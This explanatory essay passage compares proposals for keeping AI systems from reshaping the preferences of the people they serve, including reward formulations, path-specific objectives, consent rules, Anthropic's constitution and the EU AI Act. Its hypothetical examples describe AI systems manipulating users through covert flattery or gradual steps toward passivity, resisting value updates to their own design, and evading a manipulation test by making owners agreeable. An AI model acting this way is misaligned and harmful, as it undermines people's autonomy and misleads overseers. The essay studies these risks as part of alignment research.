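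The system isn't penalized for this because R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) depends on how much water Charlie drinks but not on what the system does to his mind. Carroll and colleagues note that their framework doesn't let a person directly rate a change in their own preferences. Hibbard's formula has an advantage here because today's Charlie would explore a simulation of the whole future, including his anxious later self, and could give it a low rating. Hibbard calls it an interesting question how people would value futures in which their own values had changed. If they would hate the change, as critics of the argument suppose, a present-day judge would count it as a loss without any extra penalty in the formula.

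### Relearning values as people change

Preferences fixed at one time cannot reflect what a person learns later. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences at the start, when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns even if he was bound to question them later. They call this *reward lock-in*, by analogy with "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could freeze the values of a whole society.

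An initial-reward system may even try to stop a person from changing their mind. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping someone in a cooking game, where the player comes to enjoy whatever task they do. At the start, the player cares only about the score and delivering plates. Delivering a single onion would make them enjoy delivering onions, and they would then spend less time on plates. The robot therefore has a reason to block them from picking up the first onion, even when the onion would raise the score.

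Hibbard thinks that people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world by their old values, and asks whether anyone would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the present. His answer is to have the system relearn people's values regularly, perhaps at every step. Carroll and colleagues write the corresponding objective as

Σ R(θₜ; s_τ, a_τ, s_τ₊₁), summed from τ = t to t + H − 1.

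At each time t, the system plans the next H steps and evaluates the whole plan by the preferences the person holds at t. In the bliss example, it never starts to reshape anyone's preferences, because people who prefer an active life rate a plan for bliss at −10 per period. It also treats Derek better, since it stops encouraging him once he dislikes being a poet.

However, relearning accepts any change that has already happened. Suppose a woman's days can range from 0 (fully active) to 10 (permanent bliss), she starts at 0, and she always prefers a day one point more passive than the ones she is used to. A system that relearns her preferences every year and satisfies them will bring her to 10 in ten years, giving her what she wants at every step. A system that kept to her first year's preferences would have stopped at 1. The result of relearning is very close to the forum commenter's "choice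 engineering", but neither the system nor anyone else has to plan it.

Relearning also conflicts with the objective it updates. Hibbard recognises that a system might remove the updates from its own design if it calculated that this would better serve its present utility function. He would make the updates part of the system's definition, so that it carries them out even if they score badly by its current values. A system that could foresee its updates might also try to keep people from changing at all, because this too would serve its present utility function.

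### When norms move and assistants lag

Tomašev and colleagues modelled in 2026 what happens when assistants serve a record of their users' past values while social norms change. Let V be a user's values, M the assistant's record of them, and E the values that best fit current conditions. Then

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

The assistant keeps a record of its user's values and pulls the user towards the recorded values with strength α. The user also learns from the surrounding society, whose values are E, at rate w, and the assistant updates its record towards the user's current values at rate λ. If E moves at a steady speed v, the user's values eventually lag behind it by v(α + λ)/(λw).

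With the researchers' default settings for these three quantities (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40v. Without the assistant's pull, it would be 20v. If the assistant updates its record ten times more slowly, the lag grows to 220v. If it never updates the record, as under initial reward, the equations imply that the user's values move a third as fast as the norms, so the gap keeps growing.

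In simulations of a sudden, very large shift in norms, weakly anchored users recovered quickly, while strongly anchored users stayed stuck. The stuck users kept relying on their assistants because each assistant still matched its owner. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". They also consider norms that partly follow public opinion. If institutions respond to opinion as fast as people learn, norms move at half the speed that outside forces would otherwise produce, or a third of that speed with the default assistant.

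The model involved no real users, and it assumes that an assistant that acts on old values pulls its user towards them. The equations show how harmful such a pull would be if it exists. They also assume that the best values for a society are whatever fits its current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claims, and they accept that resisting social change is sometimes a moral duty. But their proposed remedy, adaptive alignment, depends on this assumption about the best values. The assistant's pull would weaken as the gap between the user and E widened, so somebody would have to tell the system what E is. In a society that was turning cruel, the remedy would make it harder for a decent person to keep their old values.

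Carroll and colleagues also mention the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people should choose by a weighted combination of what their past, present and future selves value, but they add that it is unclear how anyone would choose the weights. The proposal would give growth some weight, but it would also give part of the decision to selves that the system can shape.

### What people would have wanted anyway

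*Natural-shift reward* tries to let people's preferences develop without letting the system direct them. It rates each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The inner sum averages over everything the person might have come to want, weighting each possibility by its probability. Earlier proposals of this kind include a recommender that is penalised for shifting preferences and an agent that learns only what it would have learned under a default policy.

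In the bliss example, the person keeps their current preferences if the system does nothing, so the scores are the same as under initial reward. But suppose some people come to prefer bliss without the system's influence, and let p be the probability that a particular woman would have done so by now. Bliss then scores −10(1 − p) + 10p = 20p − 10 per period, and an active life scores 5(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 3p. Bliss scores higher when p exceeds 15/23, or about 65%. The system would then give her bliss even if she still wanted an active life, because she would probably have changed her mind if the system had done nothing.

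It is also hard to define what somebody would have wanted without the system. On a video site, "doing nothing" could mean showing random videos, showing the newest ones, or having no site. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in their clickbait example, and call this choice somewhat arbitrary. The problem is manageable for a narrow product over a few weeks, because a company could withhold the product from a random group of users and see how their tastes develop. This would give a fair estimate for the average user, but not for any particular one.

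The question may have no useful answer for a household system that has arranged someone's days for twenty years. Without the system, she might have had different friends, worked a different job and lived in a different city, and nobody could tell which of those possible lives should determine the preferences that count. The definition is therefore least reliable for the systems with the most power over people, which are the ones that could carry out the plan in the argument.

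The baseline can also be bad. If nine companies' assistants are pushing a man towards passivity, the tenth company's inaction baseline includes their influence, and its system will serve the tastes they produce. The objective also doesn't reward a system for helping people become wiser than they would have been, which is what a good tutor or therapist does. It doesn't help Derek either, because he would have stayed ambitious if nobody had encouraged him, so the system still pushes him into poetry.

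### Idealised preferences

The remaining option is to pick one set of preferences, θ*, and judge everything by it. Carroll and colleagues call this *privileged reward*:

Σ R(θ*; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Unlike θ₀, θ* need not belong to the person at any time. In the bliss example, the choice of θ* settles everything:

| Objective | Starts out preferring an active life | Starts out in bliss |
|---|---|---|
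| Initial reward | Active life | Bliss |
| Natural-shift reward, if preferences stay put without the system | Active life | Bliss |
| Privileged reward, θ* = preference for an active life | Active life | Active life |
| Privileged reward, θ* = preference for bliss | Bliss | Bliss |

Only the option in the third row takes people out of bliss, and it does so against their wishes. Anyone who endorses that result needs a reason to trust one set of preferences over the other.

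The best-known attempt to supply such a reason is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, proposed in 2004. The system would act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were closer to the people they wish they were. Carroll and colleagues classify this as a privileged reward and compare it with the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows everything and can vividly picture everyone's experience.

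Extrapolation deals with lock-in better than initial reward does. A man who held the prejudices of 1800 might have dropped many of them if he had known more, so a system that followed his extrapolated preferences would not be bound by them. Such a system could also withhold bliss from someone who already endorses it, if a better-informed version of that person would refuse it.

Nobody can ask the idealised person what they prefer. Carroll and colleagues argue that no real person could reach such a state of mind. The alternative is to correct ordinary people's answers for every bias, but they argue that this needs a complete model of human bias, which nobody knows how to write. Someone also has to decide what the idealisation includes. One designer might count a wish to stay close to one's family as part of who a person is, while another might treat it as status quo bias to correct. The first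 designer's idealised person would refuse the experience machine, and the second's may accept it. Yudkowsky's wording leaves part of this decision to people's own wishes about who to be, but those wishes are meta-preferences, which a system can also reshape.

The system could therefore influence the result by changing the people the extrapolation starts from. Someone who already loves the jar and wants only to love it more may not change their mind when they know more. Designers can block this by extrapolating only from people as they were before the system existed, as Hibbard does with his list of judges. That raises the question of the starting date again, though the date matters less when the idealised person can outgrow the preferences they started with.

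A system could also influence the extrapolation itself. A person who hears the case for contentment first may end up with different preferences from one who hears the case for ambition first. If the system chooses the order and scores more when the idealised person is easy to satisfy, it has a reason to manipulate that imaginary person, much as the lawyer's assistant might manipulate the lawyer, by presenting only the arguments for idleness. Hibbard's simulations carry the same risk if the acting program can choose how to present each future to the people who judge it. A fixed procedure that the system cannot adjust would remove that reason, but the designers would have to write it in advance, with no idealised person to check it against.

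## Proposals that restrict how a system may influence people

Designers could also leave the objective unchanged and limit what the system may do to people. The simplest limit is a flat ban on changing its principal's preferences, which would rule out the brain surgery, the flattery and the gradual household plan.

### A flat ban

Nobody could follow such a ban literally. A good piano teacher leaves her pupils wanting to play harder music. A man who learns from an assistant that a job involves night shifts may want it less. Even asking people what they want can change the answer. *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, reviews research showing that people often form a preference only when somebody asks for it. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. A system that asked about its principal's wishes in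 order to obey the ban might therefore change those wishes and break it. Kanwal and Tran call preventing all influence "an implausible goal".

If the ban covered every change, whatever its cause, the system would also have to stop its principal's friends from changing her mind. A workable ban needs a comparison with what would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues supply one with *constrained real-time reward*, which maximises real-time reward but allows only policies that match the inaction baseline:

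maximise Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction).

In the bliss example, if the person's preferences would stay the same were the system to do nothing, the constraint forbids reshaping them at any horizon, and the system gives the person an active life.

The constraint also rules out much that people want. Carroll and colleagues worked out the best permitted policy in five of their examples. In four it was to do nothing, and in the fifth it was to show ordinary news, which they had treated as the default. The constraint keeps the system from showing Bob conspiracy theories, but it also prevents it from nudging Diana to exercise. The examples are tiny, and nearly every action in them is meant to influence someone, so they may exaggerate how often a real system would have to stay idle.

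But the requirement is very strict, because it forbids any difference between the two probabilities, however small. Suppose a student has a 10% chance of coming to love mathematics this year without a tutor and an 11% chance with one. The tutor violates the constraint, just as brain surgery that raised the chance to 100% would. An assistant that talks to somebody every day could hardly avoid changing some such probability by a percentage point.

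Matching probabilities doesn't protect particular people either. If one user in ten would have come to prefer bliss anyway, a system could talk those users out of it and persuade the same number of others to prefer it, without changing the overall probabilities.

### Removing the reason to change people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) take a less strict approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They train a system so that it gains nothing by changing people, but accept that it may still change them by accident.

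"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers cannot easily specify a reward for it, perhaps because no ranking of its possible states would be defensible. It is manipulable if deliberate action can easily make it worse. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a company to specify which beliefs its software should promote. The rest of the world is *robust*, and designers can use ordinary rewards for changes to it.

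The method uses a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. A system has an incentive to control people's preferences if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through their preferences, to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues break the chain by removing two kinds of arrow from the model that the system trains on. In the household example, the diagram would look like this:

| Arrow | Example | In training |
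|---|---|---|
| Action → world | The system cancels a dinner with friends | Stays |
| Action → preferences | The system praises its owner's independence | Removed |
| World → preferences | After months without such dinners, she stops wanting them | Removed |
| Preferences → reward | She rates her week by what she wants | Stays |

Removing only the arrow from action to preferences would not be enough, because the system could still change what its owner wants by changing her circumstances. In the gradual household plan, it does this by emptying her calendar.

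With both arrows removed, the system scores an action a by the reward that would follow if the world responded to a but people's preferences developed as they would have under some default action ā. Farquhar and colleagues call this a *path-specific objective*. In the bliss example, a default that leaves preferences alone gives the same scores as initial reward, so the system provides an active life.

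No experiment can measure this score directly over more than one step, because the person would have to live with one action while her preferences responded to another. The most principled way for designers to estimate it is to simulate how preferences would develop under a default policy that they trust. They can also write a rule for how preferences usually drift, or assume that preferences will stay as they are now. Hibbard's formula and the agent that learns what it would have learned under a default policy closely resemble this approach. But a path-specific objective starts from the person's actual preferences at each decision, so it can respond when they change for other reasons.

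### An ice cream and a news feed

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small simulated world where an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream. A long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river, and the agent can push them in.

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and scores 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there. By that calculation the short path earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one and scores 1.

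The researchers then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took the short path, which raised its average score to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as sensible, because the agent adapts to changes it did not seek. The same behaviour is less reassuring when the delicate thing is a person's wishes, because an assistant that accidentally gave someone a taste for bliss would then continue to satisfy it.

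The other test used the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues, in which population-based training had made recommenders change users' interests faster. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty to the site as robust, because they thought a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. When they compared recommenders to copy the best ones, they calculated each score as if users' preferences had followed a default course.

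All three ways of estimating that course slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy or appreciably affecting loyalty. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it.

Even so, preferences drifted under every method. Users in this simulation always became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences a little. An accurate recommender changed them more because it showed people the same topics more often. The path-specific recommenders changed users' preferences because they served users well, although nothing in their training rewarded the change.

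The method therefore needs a further condition, which Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*: actions not aimed at the delicate thing must be unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives use as a mallet. Finding an ordinary action that damages something shows that it is unstable, but nobody knows how to prove that something is stable. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. The small effects in the Facebook experiments are consistent with that.

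A taste for an easier life may be much less stable. The woman always prefers a day slightly more passive than she is used to. If designers assumed at each decision that her preferences would stay the same, a system with a path-specific objective would also lead her to permanent bliss, without ever having to try to change her.

### A test for manipulation

Designers might instead look for signs that a system is manipulating people. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong considers a test based on how hard a system works to produce one set of human values. The same objective can take many forms that differ only in how highly they score each set of values. These differences affect the system's behaviour only if it can influence what people want, in which case a small change in the scoring may lead it to give people quite different values.

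Suppose engineers train two household systems. One scores a few extra points whenever its owner loves bliss, and the other whenever she loves counting blades of grass. A system that doesn't manipulate her would leave her with the same preferences in either case, so if she comes to love bliss with one and counting grass with the other, the systems have been manipulating her.

Armstrong found that a manipulative system could pass the test by turning its owner into someone who agrees to anything it suggests. Such an owner would be useful under nearly every version of the objective, so different versions would produce the same person and the test would detect nothing. The test might also miss passive bliss, if bliss is so easy to provide that many versions of the objective favour it.

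### Letting every version of the person decide

For a tutor or a therapist, influence is the point of the service. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that permits it when every version of the person would be at least as well off as with no system. For each set of preferences θ that the person could come to hold, let EU_θ(π) be the expected total that policy π earns when θ rates every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

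EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ.

*ParetoUD* then picks one of these policies that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other permitted policy is better by one set of preferences without being worse by another.

In the bliss example, if inaction leaves the person with an active life, the totals over H periods are:

| Policy | Rated by current preferences | Rated by reshaped preferences |
|---|---|---|
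| Inaction | 5H | 2H |
| Permanent bliss | −10H | 10H |

Bliss fails by the person's current preferences at every horizon. It would fail even if the reshaped person rated it at a million, because the rule never adds together ratings from different versions of the person. The ratings therefore don't have to be on a common scale, whereas real-time reward requires one.

This protection is weaker when inaction is a poor alternative. Suppose that without the system the person has a duller life, which the current preferences rate at 3 per period and the reshaped ones at 1. Over 15 periods, inaction scores 45 and 15. A policy of thirteen active periods and two of bliss scores 13 × 5 − 2 × 10 = 45 by the current preferences and 13 × 2 + 2 × 10 = 46 by the reshaped ones. ParetoUD permits this policy because, by the current preferences, good service in the active periods offsets the loss from the bliss,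 even though the first period of bliss permanently replaces what the person wants.

The rule misses the replacement because the ratings cover what happens to a person, not the change in their preferences. The same gap appears in the case of Charlie, who wants to drink more water. ParetoUD lets the system make him anxious about dehydration because every version of him would prefer that he drink more.

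More often, the rule forbids too much, leaving Bob, Diana and Derek exactly as they were. Every version of a person that a system could bring about has a veto, so a more powerful system has to satisfy more versions, including stranger ones. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction may often be the only permitted policy, and suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system. *Constructive Alignment* concludes that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations.

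The rule does permit some useful help. Taylor, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's present self and both possible future selves consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But the rule does not determine which one, and whoever chooses the career to encourage also decides what Taylor will come to want.

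### Putting a price on being changed

Carroll and colleagues suggest that future versions of their framework could let people rate changes to their own preferences directly. The framework would then account for meta-preferences, such as the wish not to be remade. How much these protect people depends on whether the system can weigh them against other goals or must never violate them.

Suppose the current preferences charge a one-off 50 points for being reshaped. Under real-time reward, reshaping then scores −10 − 50 in the first period and 10 in each of the other H − 1 periods, a total of 10H − 70. Leaving the person alone scores 5H. The two tie at 14 periods, and reshaping wins from 15 onwards. Like a stronger dislike of bliss, a larger charge only postpones that point:

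| One-off charge | Reshaping wins from |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 periods |
| 50 | 15 periods |
| 500 | 105 periods |
| 5,000 | 1,005 periods |

Each extra 5 points of penalty adds one more period of protection. If a period is a day, even a penalty of 5,000 protects people for less than three years. A constraint that forbids reshaping preferences without permission would hold at every horizon, because no amount of later satisfaction could justify breaking it.

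A recurring penalty could also work. If reshaping lost 6 points in every period, including those in which the person no longer objected, it would score 4H − 20, which is always less than 5H. But the original refusal would then continue to count after the person stopped objecting, as it does under a constraint.

### Asking first

A complete ban on changing people's preferences would also prevent changes that they ask for. Alice wants help to enjoy healthy food, and a smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes. A more reasonable rule would let a system change someone's preferences only if they agreed beforehand. Loosemore expected such a rule to stop choice engineering, because people would refuse to be influenced this way when asked.

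In the bliss example, he is right if the system asks about the whole plan. Someone who rates bliss at −10 per period will say no, and under the rule, that answer overrides anything they might say later. The monks could still have the state they asked for. The rule would also make good use of what the system knows about a person's values, since a system that understands its principal can tell when a plan would change something they care about, and ask.

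It is harder to apply when the system asks about one step at a time. The woman in the earlier example moves from level 0 (fully active days) to level 10 (permanent bliss), always preferring the next level up. Suppose she rates a day at minus the square of its distance from her favourite. At the start her favourite is level 1, so she rates level 1 at 0 and level 10 at −81. If the system asks about one level at a time, she sincerely agrees ten times and ends up with a life she would have refused at the start.

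The person agreed to each change before it happened, and the system never lied about the next step. The series of tastier meals works the same way. Each time, the person consents based on preferences that the previous step produced, so the later agreements don't show that the person, as they were at the first step, accepted the last one.

The rule could require the system to tell her, before the first step, that people who take this path usually end up at level 10, and to get her consent to going there. She would say no, or agree to go only as far as level 3. But a strict version of the rule would block ordinary growth. Many people at fifty enjoy quiet lives that would have appalled them at twenty, and they got there by steps they were free to take. It seems fairer to require this consent only when the system chooses the steps or can foresee where they lead.

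A system that writes the question can influence the answer, as the medical example suggests. "Would you like fewer obligations?" will get more agreement than "Would you like to lose touch with your friends?", even if both describe the same plan. People may also be unable to judge a change they have never experienced, or to understand the question, as the forum commenter warned.

Consent can also conflict with a later change of mind. Suppose Alice told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and now she tells it to order a burger. If the assistant refuses, it holds her to a decision she may have good reason to abandon. But if her new request overrides the old one, the assistant could escape the restriction by first soothing her worries about her health. The request alone isn't enough to tell whether the assistant caused her change of mind, so a sensible rule would have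 to consider what it did between the two requests.

### Five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran build meta-preferences into a system as limits on which policies it may use. The system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being, using only policies that satisfy five constraints. They think of a person's preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, so one layer can conflict with another.

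An honest, gradual move into bliss would satisfy several of the constraints:

| Constraint | What it limits | Effect on a gradual, honest move into bliss |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between layers of preference | Little once she wants only bliss, because nothing conflicts |
| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction as judged at the end | None, because she approves by then |
| Bounded influence | Distance from a baseline | Can stop it |
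| Epistemic integrity | Growth in factual errors that shape preferences | None if the system tells the truth |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options while her preferences are unclear | Weak if the system is confident about what she wants |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because it relies on the person's preferences at the end, which the system has had the most time to influence. Kanwal and Tran mention alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a longer window, but use endorsement at the end for simplicity. Empowerment restricts the system least when the system is most certain about what the person values, so the restriction could weaken as the system learns more about those values.

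Most of the protection therefore comes from bounded influence. Let Δₜ be the distance between the preferences the person would be expected to have at time t under the system's policy and those they would have under a baseline policy. The constraint requires

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B and Δₜ ≤ δ at every t.

B is a budget for total influence. As written, δ limits how far the person can be from the baseline at any moment, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. This protects better against a slow series of steps. If the baseline keeps the woman at level 0 and δ is 3, the system can take her no further than level 3, even if she would willingly go on. A limit on speed alone would let her reach level 10 by small steps, unless the budget ran out first.

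A one-point change that lasts fifty years uses as much of the budget as a ten-point change that lasts five, although the bigger change seems much more alarming. The formula also compares average preferences, so a policy with a 10% chance of moving someone to level 10 and a 90% chance of leaving them at 0 would pass a limit of 1, just like a policy that moves them to level 1 for certain.

Unlike constrained real-time reward, this proposal allows some influence, and the baseline need not be inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline for a tutoring system. They also recognise that a baseline of no intervention may be wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They leave open the choice of baseline, measure of distance and size of the budget. They suggest that the limits should become stricter as a system gains influence, so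 a companion that someone talks to every day would need stricter limits than a tool used once.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Companies and legislators have had to write rules without a formula. Anthropic trains its assistant Claude using *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude should behave. Under it, Claude should influence people's beliefs and actions only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, who wrote the document, rank being broadly ethical, which includes being honest, above being helpful.

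These rules would forbid the covert flattery that kept a lonely man at home, because it exploited his loneliness without giving him a reason to stay. They would permit an honest argument that persuades a lawyer to give up her career. But the rules restrict methods, and models in the persuasion experiments changed many people's minds without relying on manipulative tactics. The rules might also permit the better and better meals, since each is an honest offer of something the person wants.

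Another provision comes closer to covering the example of the meals. Anthropic does not want Claude to encourage reliance on itself that is against a person's real interests, but accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. This could rule out a gradual plan if Claude considers what the person would have endorsed on reflection before the plan began. If it considers only what they would endorse afterwards, the provision has the same weakness as reflective endorsement.

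The honesty rules apply to Claude's own assertions. When a user asks for help with an advertisement or a study of propaganda, separate rules about harm apply. Training makes a model more likely to follow the constitution but does not make breaking it impossible, as a mathematical constraint would.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies and other users of AI, whatever their systems were trained to value. *Article 5* bans selling or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chart of the April 2023 draft in Taylor Wessing's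 *AI Act* (2023) already includes both conditions.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. In this respect it goes further than a path-specific objective, which removes the system's reason to change people but still allows it to change them as a side effect. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act's general exceptions, such as the one for national security, also apply to the banned practices.

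A company that used covert flattery to cut a man off from his friends could well break this law, if a court accepted that he had suffered significant harm. An assistant that left him just as isolated through honest offers probably would not, because it would have used no banned technique. The law also concerns distorted decisions and their harms, so changing what someone wants is not enough by itself to break it.

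Harm would be hard to prove in the case of bliss, because the person in the jar would testify that they had never been happier. A court would have to decide whether to accept that testimony or go by what the person wanted before. Their children might have a simpler case. They could argue that they had lost a parent, since the law also counts significant harm to other people.
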